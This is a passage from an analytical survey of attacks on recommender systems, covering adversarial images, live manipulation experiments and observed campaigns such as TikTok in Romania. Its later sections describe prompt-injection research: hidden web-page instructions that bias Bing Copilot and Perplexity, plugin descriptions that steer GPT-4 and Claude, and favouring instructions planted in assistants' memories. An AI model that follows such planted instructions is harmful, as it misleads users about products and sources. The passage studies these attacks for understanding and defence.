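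Promotion also made recommendations somewhat worse. Under the insider's attack on the similarity recommender, the recovery rate for lists of five fell from 1.87% to 1.40% on the Amazon data. Liu and Larson promoted only one item at a time and did not test several together, which would compete with one another as well as with honest sellers' items.

Compressing the pictures or reducing their colour depth didn't reliably stop either the insider or the expert, except at levels that would leave the recommender little visual information. *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2023) proposes reconstructing each picture to remove the attacker's changes. Against the one-step version of the *TAaMR* attack on Amazon data, this reduced the mean change in predicted score from 2.6–10.6 to 0.12–0.54 across four settings. That is a large reduction, but given Liu and Larson's results, a smaller change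 in score doesn't establish how many lists the item would still reach.

### Perturbing the learned vectors

Another line of research leaves pictures alone and adds small changes directly to the vectors that a recommender has learned. Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings*, describe the method, which He and colleagues had introduced. ("Embedding" is another word for a learned vector.) With θ for all the user and item vectors and D for the change, the problem is

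choose D to maximise Loss(θ + D), with ‖D‖ ≤ e

This closely resembles the formula for an adversarial picture, but the goal is degradation. The loss is the one from pairwise training.

He and colleagues found that a change with e = 1 lowered the quality of the lists, measured by NDCG, by 55%, while a random change of the same size lowered it by only 10%. A random change has less effect because it mostly points in directions that don't affect a given user's score. If vectors have n entries, a random change to an item's vector typically moves a user's score by 1/√n as much as a change of the same size aimed at that user, so with 64 entries the aimed change moves the score eight times as much. The advantage is smaller when one change has to affect many users with different tastes.

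These first experiments made each change in a single step. Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues take many small steps, recalculating the direction each time and keeping the total change within the limit. In the version in Merra's thesis, 25 steps with a limit of about 0.1 did more damage to a music recommender than one step with a limit of 0.5.

The defence, adversarial personalised ranking, trains the recommender to minimise

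Loss(θ) + λ × Loss(θ + D)

At each stage, the trainer finds a harmful change D, then adjusts the model's parameters θ so that it ranks well both with and without D. The constant λ sets how much the harmful case counts. He et al. reported that this training reduced the effect of single-step changes by up to 88%.

No seller can carry out such an attack, since it requires editing the model itself. An intruder with that access could raise an item's score directly and wouldn't need subtle changes. Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues want to know whether a small shift in the vectors, such as when the service adds new users or products, could greatly reduce quality. They say they are not modelling an intruder. Their test is a fair one of how fragile a model is, but ordinary updates aren't chosen to do the most harm, so the damage they cause may be closer to that of the random change.

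A recommender that is robust to this test can still be vulnerable to altered pictures. A recommender called AMR applies the same training to the picture features in VBPR. In Liu and Larson's insider attack on the Amazon data, the hit ratio reached 74.8% for AMR, compared with 26.8% for ordinary VBPR. In Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues' experiments, ten-step changes of up to 8 per pixel raised the number of men's sandals in AMR's top 20 from 0.39 to 2.13. Merra attributes this vulnerability to AMR being trained against changes to the features, whereas these attackers change pixels. A small change in pixels can change the features far more than any change used in training.

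A survey by Deldjoo and colleagues found that by 2020 adversarial training was nevertheless the most common defence against this family of attacks, and that researchers mostly judged attacks by how much they reduced accuracy. Neither practice helped much in judging how well an attack promoted an item.

### Pictures and text together

*Band Together* simulates an attacker who promotes an item by changing its image and text together. The attacker has full access to a trained recommender and can change each set of features by up to 10% of its length. The attack's objective is the sigmoid of the gap between the target and the K-th item. The experiments use three Amazon datasets and attack 100 unpopular items in each, one at a time. Each target has only five recorded interactions.

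The users who respond most to a change in an item's picture are often not those who respond most to a change in its text. The average overlap between the two groups ranged from 26% to 58% of their combined members. The paper therefore adds a term that rewards changes for which the picture and text gradients point the same way. The term made little difference to the attacker. On baby products with VBPR, it raised the hit ratio from 4.11% to 4.14%.

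The defence is again adversarial training. The defender can't know which item a seller will promote, so training treats every item as a possible target. Each step uses the same alignment term to search for changes to the picture and text features that make the model misrank pairs of items, then trains the model to rank those pairs correctly. The model is therefore trained on attacks that degrade its rankings but tested on attacks that promote a particular item.

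The table shows hit ratios for lists of 50 before and after the strongest attack. MMGCN is a recommender that treats users and items as a network. The last column gives the drop in the recovery rate for lists of ten when there is no attack.

| Recommender | Data | Without defence | With defence | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBPR | Baby products | 0.67% → 4.14% | 0.62% → 1.54% | 5% |
| VBPR | Sports | 0.025% → 7.28% | 0.024% → 0.026% | 13% |
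| VBPR | Clothing | 0.036% → 1.44% | 0.030% → 0.038% | 13% |
| MMGCN | Baby products | 0.62% → 3.42% | 0.48% → 0.52% | 17% |
| MMGCN | Sports | 0.024% → 0.58% | 0.034% → 0.041% | 18% |
| MMGCN | Clothing | 0.014% → 9.13% | 0.015% → 0.032% | 8% |

In the last row, an unpopular garment went from about 6 users' lists to about 3,600 when the recommender had no defence. With the defence, it reached about 13 lists.

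Whether the loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on what the service wants to protect. On baby products, defending MMGCN reduced the number of users with their hidden item in the top ten by about 140 out of 19,445. One successful attack on the undefended model would have put an unwanted product on about 540 more lists, taking one of the 50 places on each. A service that cared only about average accuracy might do better to accept an occasional attack, but a marketplace might prefer the defence if it has promised its sellers fair treatment or worries about many dishonest sellers at once.

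The protection also depends on training against changes as large as the attacker's. For VBPR on sports products, a one-step attack with changes of up to 10% multiplied the hit ratio by 258 on the undefended model. The same attack multiplied the ratio by 141 when the model had trained against changes of 2.5%, but raised it by only a tenth after training against 10%. The experiments didn't include attacks above 10%.

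*Band Together* says the defence works partly by disrupting the gradients that attackers follow, so an attacker who searched by trial and error instead might do better than the attackers in these tests. On sports products with the defended VBPR, four versions of the attack all raised the hit ratio by exactly 10.32%. This could mean that the item can hardly be moved up the rankings, or that all four were following the same uninformative gradient.

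The attacker here also differs from a seller. Sellers can change a photo or a sentence, but they can't set the resulting features to whatever they like, and there may be no photo or sentence that produces the features in these attacks. *Band Together* presents full access as a worst case for training a stronger defence, and the undefended figures are best read as a worst case too. Liu and Larson's insider attack is closer to practice in one respect, because it produces an actual picture.

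### When one answer replaces a list

*Band Together* cites two attacks from 2024 on recommenders that read item text. Both used language models to rewrite the text and raise an item's rank. The paper also describes a defence against one of them, Zhang, Liu and colleagues' *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model Based Recommendation*, in which another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, rewrites suspicious text before the recommender reads it. This is the text counterpart of compressing an image. Rewriting may remove odd phrasing, but if it preserves the meaning, it also preserves false claims, such as a claim that a kettle is the quietest on the market.

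These attacks still target lists, but a chatbot or a shopping agent (a program that chooses a product for the user and may also buy it) can recommend a single item. K is then 1, and hit ratio and exposure are the same, because an item is either in first place or unseen.

An attack that succeeds when a service recommends a list of items can fail when it recommends only one. Attack Q in the earlier worked example had a hit ratio of 2/3 because it put the target in second place for two of the three users. If the service named only one item, the hit ratio would be zero. Nazary and colleagues' tests of rewritten film descriptions measured average places in lists of 50, so they provide little evidence about single answers. A film that climbs from 25th place to 15th is no more likely to be the one film that a chatbot names.

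Demotion is easier when the system shows one item instead of a list of ten, because the attacker has to lift only one competitor above the leading item, not ten. The displaced item also loses all its exposure, whereas on a list it would have dropped only to second place.

Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. The attacker's goal is then better written as a probability:

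Named(t) = average over users and questions of P(retrieved) × P(chosen, if retrieved)

Many such systems first retrieve a few products and then have the language model choose among them. Suppose a search retrieves a kettle for 20% of relevant questions, and the model picks it 50% of the time when it is retrieved. The kettle is then the answer to 10% of those questions. A title that matches more searches could raise the 20%, and a more persuasive description could raise the 50%. An experiment that gives the model a fixed set of products that always includes the target can only measure changes in the 50%. Liu and Larson's experiment has a similar limit, because they added the new item to the candidates themselves.

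A chatbot may mention a product to advise against it, so experimenters need to count recommendations, or purchases if the agent buys things, rather than mentions. They also need to repeat each question enough times to separate the effect of the new text from chance. If a chatbot recommends a kettle in 10 of 100 runs before the text changes and 14 of 100 after, the difference could easily be luck.

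When the system returns a single answer instead of a list, promotion more closely resembles misclassification. The system picks one item from a catalogue much as a classifier picks one label from a set, and the attacker wants it to pick a particular one. But as with a list, there is usually no correct answer. The seller also changes one of the possible answers rather than the customer's question, whereas an attack on a classifier changes the input to be labelled.

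## Deliberate tests on live services

All the experiments described so far used recommenders that the researchers had trained. A few researchers have tried to change what live services recommend, including YouTube, Amazon and Bing. They couldn't see the models or the predicted scores, they faced whatever defences the service had, and they had to avoid harming its customers.

### Changing a user's history from another website

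In *Take This Personally* (2013), Xing, Meng and colleagues altered the activity that YouTube, Google search and Amazon had recorded for a user. The user only had to visit a web page the attacker controlled, which made their browser send requests to the service in the background (cross-site request forgery). The service logged these requests as the user's own views or searches, then personalised its suggestions to fit the false history.

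Most trials used new accounts. On Google, a short-term attack exploited the weight the search engine gave to a user's last few searches, and a long-term attack exploited the user's whole search history.

| Service | Goal | Trials | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, new accounts | A target video among the suggestions | 100 channels, 114 viewings each | Every viewing |
| YouTube, volunteers | The same, in all three viewings | 22 people | 14 people (64%) |
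| Google, short-term | A higher place on the first page | 846 pages | 44% |
| Google, short-term | From the second or third page to the first | 1,290 pages | 28% |
| Google, long-term | A higher place on the first page | 4,959 pages | 17% |
| Google, long-term | From the second or third page to the first | 11,020 pages | Under 1% |
| Amazon, new accounts | A bestseller among the home page recommendations | 3,200 products | About 78% |

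YouTube's suggestion list held 20 to 40 videos, but at most two of them depended on the user's history. On new accounts, the attack filled both places. It also worked every time for a video the researchers had just uploaded, with only 68 views. The result for the volunteers is less certain. There were only 22 of them, so the true success rate could plausibly be from about 43% to 80%, and Xing and colleagues do not report how often these people saw the channel's videos without the attack.

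The short-term effect on Google lasted for at most four searches or ten minutes. In the long-term attack, 72 of 100 promoted pages kept their gains after 60 further searches. The long-term success rates come from up to 25 attempts per page with different search terms, so an attacker with one attempt would have done worse. The researchers also tried attacks that had worked on new accounts on ten volunteers' accounts, where 97% of the short-term attacks and 78% of the long-term ones worked again.

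The Amazon result is less impressive than it looks because one of the five lists on the home page showed the top results for the customer's latest search. A false search for a product's name would therefore usually bring up that product. The success rate fell to 5% for gift cards, because Amazon's own cards appeared instead, and was also lower for unpopular products.

The precautions were fairly strong. Only volunteers and the researchers' own accounts received the false histories, and the tests promoted only one YouTube channel to the volunteers. The tests were too small to make YouTube treat the new video as generally popular.

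These results weaken the claim that attacking a recommender after training requires a stolen account. A trained model takes the user's history as its input, and Xing and colleagues changed that input without anyone's password. The services were vulnerable because they wanted to record what people do on other websites. The attacker still needed each victim to visit a particular page, usually while signed in to the service. A service could block the attack by accepting only requests that carry a code issued by its own pages, though it would collect less data for personalisation. The 2013 attacks may well no longer work.

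Some of the same researchers applied the idea to advertising in *Your online interests-Pwned!* (Meng, Xing and colleagues, 2014). The attacker is a website owner who alters visitors' interest profiles so that advertisers show them more expensive adverts. The owner has no target item and gains from any advert that pays well.

### Links between items

Many services show a list beside each item, with a title such as "People who viewed this also viewed". In 2017, Yang, Gong and Cai, in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, tried to manipulate these lists on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. They used false co-visits, in which one visitor opens two items in the same session, to make it look as if the items interest the same people. According to YouTube's published description, the link between items i and j had the strength

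similarity(i, j) = c(i, j) / (v(i) × v(j))

where c(i, j) is the number of co-visits and v is an item's total views. Suppose the last video on a list has 2,000 views, of which 40 are co-visits with the video that the list belongs to. A target with 500 views and no co-visits needs m false ones such that m / (500 + m) is greater than 40 / 2,000, which means 11. A target with 50,000 views would need 1,021. The formula favours obscure items, so YouTube left out videos with very few views.

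A link between items is a different target from a personal predicted score. The score concerns one user and one item, while the link affects everyone who opens the page, including first-time visitors with no history. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know anybody's tastes, but has to choose pages that many people open. Yang and colleagues measure success by the estimated share of all item visits that would show the target:

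Reach(t) = (views of items whose lists include t) / (views of all items)

This is close to exposure, except that it counts every place near the top of a list equally. They could compute it in simulations but not on YouTube, where they would have needed the view count of every video. For the live test, they instead counted the lists that changed and added up the past views of the videos concerned.

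On each service, the researchers picked 20 items to promote and 20 to demote, then ran the attack for three weeks after about a week of preparation. They worked from one computer, using ordinary visits and a few accounts. On YouTube, each promoted video appeared in the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos on average, which together had over 600,000 views. These were past views, so they don't show how many people saw the promoted video. If the views had accumulated evenly over three years, that would be about 550 a day. On Yelp, the average target appeared in the lists of more than 20 restaurants, and on LinkedIn, a person's profile was added to about 15 lists.

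Demotion also worked on more than half of the YouTube lists the attackers chose, but it took more false visits because they had to lift several other videos above the target. In a separate test of promotion only, Yang and colleagues set up 25 YouTube accounts with random viewing histories and got a target video into the personal recommendations of a growing share of the accounts.

The item-list tests had weaker safeguards than the 2013 tests because ordinary visitors could see the altered lists. Yang and colleagues kept the tests small, reported them to the services and confirmed that the research was exempt from ethics-board review. They discuss the risks to the services and users, but not to the sellers and restaurants whose items they demoted.

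Later simulation papers sometimes use these live tests as support. *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) cites both as successful fake-profile attacks. The tests show that false activity can change live recommendations, but neither used optimised rating profiles. They therefore don't confirm that 58 fake accounts would have the same effect on a real site as in Fang and colleagues' simulation.

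### AI search and assistants

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested two search services that write an answer instead of listing links, Bing Copilot and Perplexity. They published 50 web pages about invented cameras, books and news stories, some with hidden instructions to the language model to favour one of them. Copilot recommended an invented camera in 34.0% of answers without hidden instructions and in 59.4% with them. It recommended real cameras from established brands in 57.9%. (One answer could recommend several cameras.)

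In another test, Copilot always recommended both invented cameras before the attack. Afterward, it recommended the attacker's camera 2.5 times as often as its rival, so the rival's rate must have fallen to 40% or less. The attacker's camera already had a rate of 100%, so a measure like the hit ratio would have shown no gain, even though the attack removed the rival from most answers.

They also tested how GPT-4 and Claude 3 choose between plugins, which are outside tools an assistant can call. An exaggerated description made one plugin up to 7.2 times as likely to be chosen as a comparable competitor. The tests used the companies' real models, but with plugins that nobody else could use.

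The main limit of the camera tests is that the researchers told the search service in their questions which website to look at. A customer who just asked for a good camera would probably never have seen the invented pages. A smaller test avoided this problem. The researchers added a false note to their own laboratory's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, saying that the page was the only reliable source about the laboratory. They then asked Perplexity about the laboratory 30 times, using three models. It read the page in 23 cases and repeated the claim in all of them. However, the page was already a top result for the laboratory's name, and a camera seller faces far more competition.

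Nestaas and colleagues used low-ranked pages and made-up products to keep the attack away from ordinary users. They told the companies about the attack in March 2024 and waited 90 days before publishing. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and said it was adding protections, so the figures describe the systems as they were in early 2024.

In the BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), the journalist Thomas Germain describes publishing a page on a personal website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. The page put Germain first and cited a championship that doesn't exist. The other names were invented or belonged to journalists who had given permission. Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries above Google's search results were repeating the ranking. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that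 hardly anyone searches for this topic, which makes it easy to dominate. The test shows that a false page can reach AI answers, but it is weak evidence about products that many people search for, such as kettles or cameras.

Much of the recent research on commercial models leaves out the step in which the system finds the page. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) reports that added text in the style of reasoning or a review put a home or kitchen product in first place in 77% to 84% of trials, on models from four companies. But according to Martinez's survey of 45 studies, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), the models received a fixed list of ten products that always included the target. Pfrommer and colleagues raised a target by about three places on a Perplexity service in 2024, but Martinez notes that they too supplied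 the web addresses.

Getting a page found by the search step can be harder than influencing the answer once it is found. Martinez cites an experiment by Sharma on 112 start-ups, in which ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of the products when asked about them by name but mentioned them in only 3.3% of answers to general questions. Changing a page to influence the answer can also make it harder to find. In a simulation Martinez describes, the search step placed pages in its top 20 about 9% less often after their main text was edited, and final citations fell by 6%.

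Other researchers have avoided live services, so they put no customers at risk. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) uses a mock shop to study how shopping agents respond when a seller rewrites a product description. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) mixes false pages about invented brands with saved copies of real search results. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) uses a closed collection of 360 generated web pages to test an attack in which someone invents a quality measure and publishes pages that rank the target product first on it. The experimenters control what the agent can read, so the results can't show whether a real search engine would have found the false pages or filtered them out.

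### When several sellers try at once

If one seller gains by manipulating an assistant, competitors have a reason to do the same. Nestaas and colleagues asked Bing and Perplexity to choose among four invented products and varied how many of the product pages contained an attack. A seller did better by attacking, whatever the others did, but when all of them attacked, every product received fewer recommendations than if none had. When it used Claude 3 Opus, Perplexity often declined to recommend anything after reading several attacks.

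In an invented example, an assistant recommends each of two kettles 45% of the time and neither 10% of the time. If one seller attacks, its kettle is recommended 80% of the time and its rival's 10%. If both attack, each gets 30%. Each seller does better by attacking, whether the rival attacks (30% instead of 10%) or not (80% instead of 45%), yet both would prefer that neither attacked. Both lose out when both attack because the assistant then names neither kettle 40% of the time. If it always had to name exactly one, two equal attacks would cancel and leave each seller with half the recommendations.

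Honest improvements to a page may also cancel each other out. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) points out that earlier experiments let only one seller rewrite a page at a time. According to Martinez, the gains in the benchmark's own experiments shrank as more sellers adopted the same methods. A test with one attacker is therefore a poor guide to how much a technique would help once it became common. Nestaas and colleagues' test with several attackers is more informative, but it still assumes that every page reaches the model.

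### Live tests compared with simulations

The live tests revealed obstacles that simulations on recorded data leave out. Google flagged searches that arrived too quickly. eBay gave much more weight to visits from registered users than to anonymous ones. Some entries on Yelp's lists never moved, perhaps because businesses had paid for them. Amazon replaced some lists with purchase-based ones during the test. Yang and colleagues excluded those Amazon items, so the reported figures cover only items with stable lists.

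An AI answer may also not appear. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), which audited live product recommendations without manipulating them, only 134 of 351 Google searches returned an AI summary that the researchers' software could read. The audit treats the public ChatGPT and Gemini websites separately from the versions programmers use, because a result on one may not hold on the other.

Live results are harder to interpret because the service keeps changing. Martinez cites an audit in which the pages behind Google's AI summaries overlapped by only 18% after two months, compared with 45% for ordinary search results. A product that appears only after an attack may have appeared anyway, so researchers need an unaltered page for comparison. Results also go out of date quickly. Yang and colleagues did not know whether their attack would work on YouTube's new deep-learning recommender, which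 Google had described by the time they published.

Hardly any live test measures exposure over all users, because only the service's operator can see what every user is shown. Visits to a seller's website are a partial substitute. Martinez describes a study of a real site whose owners had rewritten some pages, without deception, to appeal to AI assistants. Visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold, but visits to the untouched pages rose 3.5-fold as ChatGPT grew. After allowing for this growth, the researchers estimated that the rewriting had multiplied visits by 1.8, though a check on periods without rewriting suggested that chance could explain the result.

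None of these tests tried to make recommendations worse for everyone or for a chosen group. A researcher can promote an invented camera without hurting anyone, but degrading a live recommender would harm its users, and measuring the damage would require data that only the service has. Researchers might still be able to run a small test with volunteers, using false histories like the ones Xing and colleagues used and asking the volunteers to rate their recommendations before and after. This would show whether an attacker can worsen recommendations for particular people, but not whether fake accounts can do so for a whole group.

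## Manipulation observed in real services

Real attackers don't publish their methods or keep an unaltered item for comparison. Observers find accounts, posts and payments, and must infer from these whether the recommendations changed and whether users acted on them. The known cases usually have good evidence of an attempt, much weaker evidence of its effect on the ranking, and almost none of its effect on users.

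### The TikTok campaign in Romania

Călin Georgescu, a little-known independent nationalist, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. On 6 December the constitutional court annulled the result, partly because the intelligence services had concluded that Russian influence operations had manipulated social media to promote him.

Albert (2024), in *TikTok and the Romanian elections*, reports that organisers used the messaging app Telegram to send promotional material to thousands of volunteers, with instructions to personalise it before posting. This made TikTok's filters less likely to flag the posts as spam or repetition. Some Romanian influencers also took money for political posts, although TikTok bans political adverts. If the volunteers were genuine supporters, they were more like the playlist fans in Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's simulations than a network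 of fake profiles.

The evidence about fake accounts is harder to assess. Romanian intelligence alleged that a coordinated network of 25,000 TikTok accounts had supported Georgescu. On 7 December 2024, in reply to questions from the European Commission, TikTok said it had seen no evidence tying such a network to the campaign. The source for this reply is the US House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a partisan staff report which argues that the Commission uses its powers to censor conservative speech. TikTok had an obvious interest in denying the link, but the intelligence services' allegation isn't proof either.

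TikTok later reported a network of about the same size. According to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026), TikTok said that in December 2024 a seller of fake engagement had used 27,217 accounts to post comments promoting Georgescu and a political party, AUR. This doesn't necessarily contradict TikTok's earlier statement, since the customer may have had no connection with Georgescu's campaign. Comments posted in December can't explain a vote in November, but December may only be when TikTok found the network.

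The House staff report also cites media reports, based on evidence from Romania's tax authority, that another Romanian party had funded the alleged Russian campaign. The source of the funding matters a great deal for deciding who was responsible but less for the ranking, because a recommender that counts comments will usually count them the same way whoever paid for them.

The main evidence about the ranking is a test by the campaign group Global Witness, which found that TikTok's For You feed strongly favoured Georgescu over a rival, Elena Lasconi. Albert considers it an open question how much of this imbalance came from malicious actors and how much from ordinary users. For example, a test account might see 60 videos supporting Georgescu and 20 supporting Lasconi. An unmanipulated feed could have shown the same split if Georgescu's supporters had posted three times as many videos, or if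 viewers had watched the videos supporting him for longer.

Many people then voted for Georgescu, but the result alone doesn't show how many did so because of TikTok. Some would have supported him anyway, and others may have heard about the campaign elsewhere. Albert notes that nobody can know whether stronger action by the platforms would have changed the result.

### The European Commission's case

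The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024 under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, cited "serious indications" that foreign actors had used TikTok to interfere in the election, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*. The investigation covers TikTok's policies on political adverts and its recommender systems, including the risk that coordinated or automated accounts might exploit them. Fortune (2024) reported that the Commission based the decision partly on declassified Romanian intelligence and set no deadline.

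The case has moved slowly. In January 2026 the Commission said it was still collecting facts and reviewing evidence, and two Romanian members of the European Parliament called its response "unacceptably slow". In February Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier called TikTok "extremely cooperative", according to Reuters' *TikTok extremely cooperative with EU's probe on Romania election, Commission spokesperson says* (2026). The case was still open on 8 October 2026. DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) reports that Regnier said the Commission was asking TikTok for a lot of information, and that the company could face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

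Even a final decision may not settle how much exposure the manipulation produced, because the legal question is whether TikTok properly assessed and reduced the risks to the election. An attack's success or failure doesn't determine whether a company met that duty. The Commission can, however, obtain evidence that outside researchers can't. On 5 December 2024, before it opened the case, it ordered TikTok to retain data. If those data include the signals behind each recommendation, investigators could estimate how much the fake comments contributed to that exposure.

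### Inflated view counts on X

In October 2026, ahead of the November US midterm elections, Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of fabricated videos on X. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's description of the videos, which included AI-made clips of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher attacking Democrats, and scores of clips making false allegations against Democratic candidates.

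The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) attributes the campaign to Matryoshka, a Russian-linked network of bots. Antibot4Navalny, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, told The Insider about 16 videos carrying CNN's logo. At least eight posts appeared on X on 11 and 12 September.

Estimates of the audience differ widely. The Stochastic Parrot's *Russia's Bots Manufactured the Number* (2026), a machine-written comparison of news coverage, cites a report that posts jumped to 200,000 views in their first hour and then levelled off. It also cites a Mother Jones estimate that one such post probably reached only a few thousand X users. If 3,000 people each watched a post once, they would account for 1.5% of its 200,000 views.

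A view count combines several things:

Views(t) = views from recommendations + views from links, searches and profiles + views by bots

Only views from recommendations measure exposure in the sense used for attacks on recommenders. An operator can increase a post's total views by having bots open it repeatedly, without the post appearing in any more people's feeds.

False views can still lead to real exposure if the recommender treats them as a sign of interest, but they can also reduce it. Suppose 3,000 people see a video and 300 of them like it, a rate of 10%. If bots raise the view count to 200,000 without adding likes, the rate drops to 0.15%. A recommender that ranks posts by likes per view would then show the video to fewer people, while one that ranks by total views would show it to more. The bots would also have to like the video to keep the rate up.

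The early jump and sudden halt suggest that X's recommender didn't spread these posts much further. If it had, genuine views would probably have kept arriving after the bots stopped. This isn't proof, because X could have restricted the posts, or the audience could have lost interest.

A high count might help the operators even if it doesn't change the video's ranking. People who find the video through a link may take it more seriously if it seems popular, and the number may impress journalists or whoever pays for the campaign. These goals are separate from exposure, and an operator can achieve some of them with very few genuine viewers. The Stochastic Parrot calls the evidence for any measurable effect on a vote, poll or race unresolved.

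### Coordinated blocks and reports on Twitter

The National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of software flaws, records a case of demotion on a real service as *CVE-2023-29218*. The entry concerns the recommendation algorithm that Twitter, now X, published in 2023. It describes attackers who arranged for many accounts to unfollow, mute, block and report the same target, which lowered the target's reputation score. According to the database, people exploited this in March and April 2023.

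A lower reputation score can demote everything an account posts. Suppose a simplified recommender multiplies a user's predicted interest in a post by its author's reputation, and shows the three posts with the highest results. Three other posts score 4.6, 4.4 and 4.1. The targeted account's post has a predicted interest of 5.0 and a reputation of 0.9, so it scores 4.5 and ranks second. If coordinated blocks reduce the reputation to 0.8, the post scores 4.0 and drops off the list. The lower reputation also applies to the account's next post.

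These buttons send a negative signal about the target's whole account, while a fake rating counts against one item. The attackers don't need to know what the target's audience likes, but they need enough accounts for the signals to have an effect.

Twitter disputes that this is a vulnerability. Its position, which NVD added in June 2023, is that it deliberately let users mute, block and report accounts and let those actions affect ranking. The design is useful when thousands of people independently block a spammer, because the recommender should learn from that. But a group that agrees to block a journalist sends the same signals, so people can misuse the feature even when it works as intended. A service could give less weight to a sudden burst of blocks from accounts that had never seen the target's posts. This would also weaken some honest reactions to a scandal, because people may block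 someone after reading about them elsewhere.

NVD rates the loss of availability as high and the loss of integrity as none. In Li and colleagues' terms, these ratings would be reversed, because demoting a chosen target is an attack on integrity. In ordinary computer security, an attack on one person's access to a service can count as an attack on availability, even if everyone else's recommendations stay the same.

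The entry doesn't give the number of accounts involved, name the targets or estimate how many readers they lost. The published code can show that blocks lower a score, but a live service may use different settings or additional rules. The evidence is therefore stronger for the mechanism than for the size of the effect.

### Instructions in an assistant's memory

In 2026 Microsoft described companies planting instructions that favoured them in the memories of AI assistants. An assistant's memory is a store of notes, such as a user's preference for short answers, that it can consult in later conversations. A company could plant a note with instructions to treat the company's products as especially trustworthy, and the assistant might follow it weeks later when the user asks which kettle to buy.

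This is promotion through one user's stored information, much like the false viewing histories that Xing and colleagues planted in their tests. It may have a large effect on that user but little effect overall. For example, suppose an assistant recommends a certain kettle in 10% of relevant answers, and a planted instruction raises that rate to 40% for 2% of users. The overall rate is then 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 40%, or 10.6%. A shop that watched only its total sales might not notice the change.

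A planted instruction may have no effect. The assistant might not save it, might not consult it, or might give more weight to other information. Even if the recommendation changes, the user may ignore it. The operator can measure the effect on answers fairly easily by asking the same question many times with and without the instruction in memory, keeping the rest of the memory the same. A clear difference would show what the instruction did. To measure the effect on purchases, the operator would also have to know what users bought.

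### Streams without listeners

Fraud on music services can look like promotion because fake accounts play particular songs repeatedly. Deezer (2026) reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that up to 85% of streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. The usual aim is to collect royalties, which doesn't require anyone to hear the music.

Suppose a service divides €1 million a month among rights holders in proportion to their streams, and genuine listeners play 100 million tracks. Someone runs 100 fake accounts that each play 300 tracks a day for 30 days. This adds 900,000 streams, which earn

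€1,000,000 × 900,000 / 100,900,000 ≈ €8,920

The money comes from other artists' royalties, even if no song has entered a single genuine user's recommendations. (The calculation ignores any subscription fees for the fake accounts, which would reduce the profit.)

The two goals also call for different behaviour. Someone promoting a song wants to concentrate fake activity on it so that it rises up people's lists, while someone collecting royalties may prefer to spread the activity across many tracks. In the example, 900 tracks with 1,000 streams each would earn as much as one track with 900,000, and would attract less attention. An unusually popular new song could lead people at the service to ask where its listeners came from.

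In October 2026, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, but these tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer excludes them from its recommendations, so a fake stream shouldn't lead to an algorithmic recommendation there, as long as Deezer has identified the track correctly. On another service, the same streams might also train the recommender, and a fraudster could then promote a song without meaning to.

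### What removal figures count

TikTok removed more than 86 million fake accounts in the first three months of 2026, or about 960,000 a day. Antipov (2026), in *Миллион забаненных ботов в день, а толку ноль*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, points out that people may have operated some of these accounts, so calling them all bots would be inaccurate. Antipov also argues that the total doesn't show whether TikTok stopped the accounts before genuine users saw their posts.

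The total fits good and bad detection equally well. If TikTok caught 90% of its fake accounts, there were about 96 million and fewer than 10 million remained. If it caught half, there were 172 million and 86 million remained. Half is plausible because, in a paid test by NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on information warfare, platforms removed just over half of the fake accounts the centre had identified. A rise in removals could mean that attackers opened more accounts, detection improved or the service removed more genuine users by mistake.

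A small network can also matter more than a large one, because a few popular accounts may reach far more people than many new accounts without followers. Antipov describes six accounts from Kazakhstan with nearly 493,000 followers in total. The operators had taken over pages that were already popular, then used them to criticise US foreign policy. However, followers are only a potential audience, and the total may count the same person several times.

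Post counts have a similar limitation. In *TikTok AI bots are amplifying Russian disinformation ahead of Moldova's elections*, Biro reports finding more than 100 TikTok accounts and 2,000 videos, and links the campaign to the Matryoshka network. The accounts published almost only AI-generated videos. This is good evidence of a sustained operation, but the videos could have reached a large part of the electorate or hardly anyone.

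DiResta writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". She recalls that some alarming campaigns with huge numbers of accounts turned out to have spent months posting to almost no audience. TikTok says that in 2024 it removed six covert networks aimed at Romanians. These networks show that people tried to influence Romanians, but the number of networks doesn't measure how much of their content Romanians saw.

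### The missing comparison

To know how much an attack increased an item's exposure, an observer needs two quantities:

effect = exposure with the attack − exposure the item would have had without it

A researcher running a simulation can train the recommender on data both with and without the manipulation, but on a real service only one of these cases occurs. An observer can only estimate the other, and each method of estimating it has a weakness.

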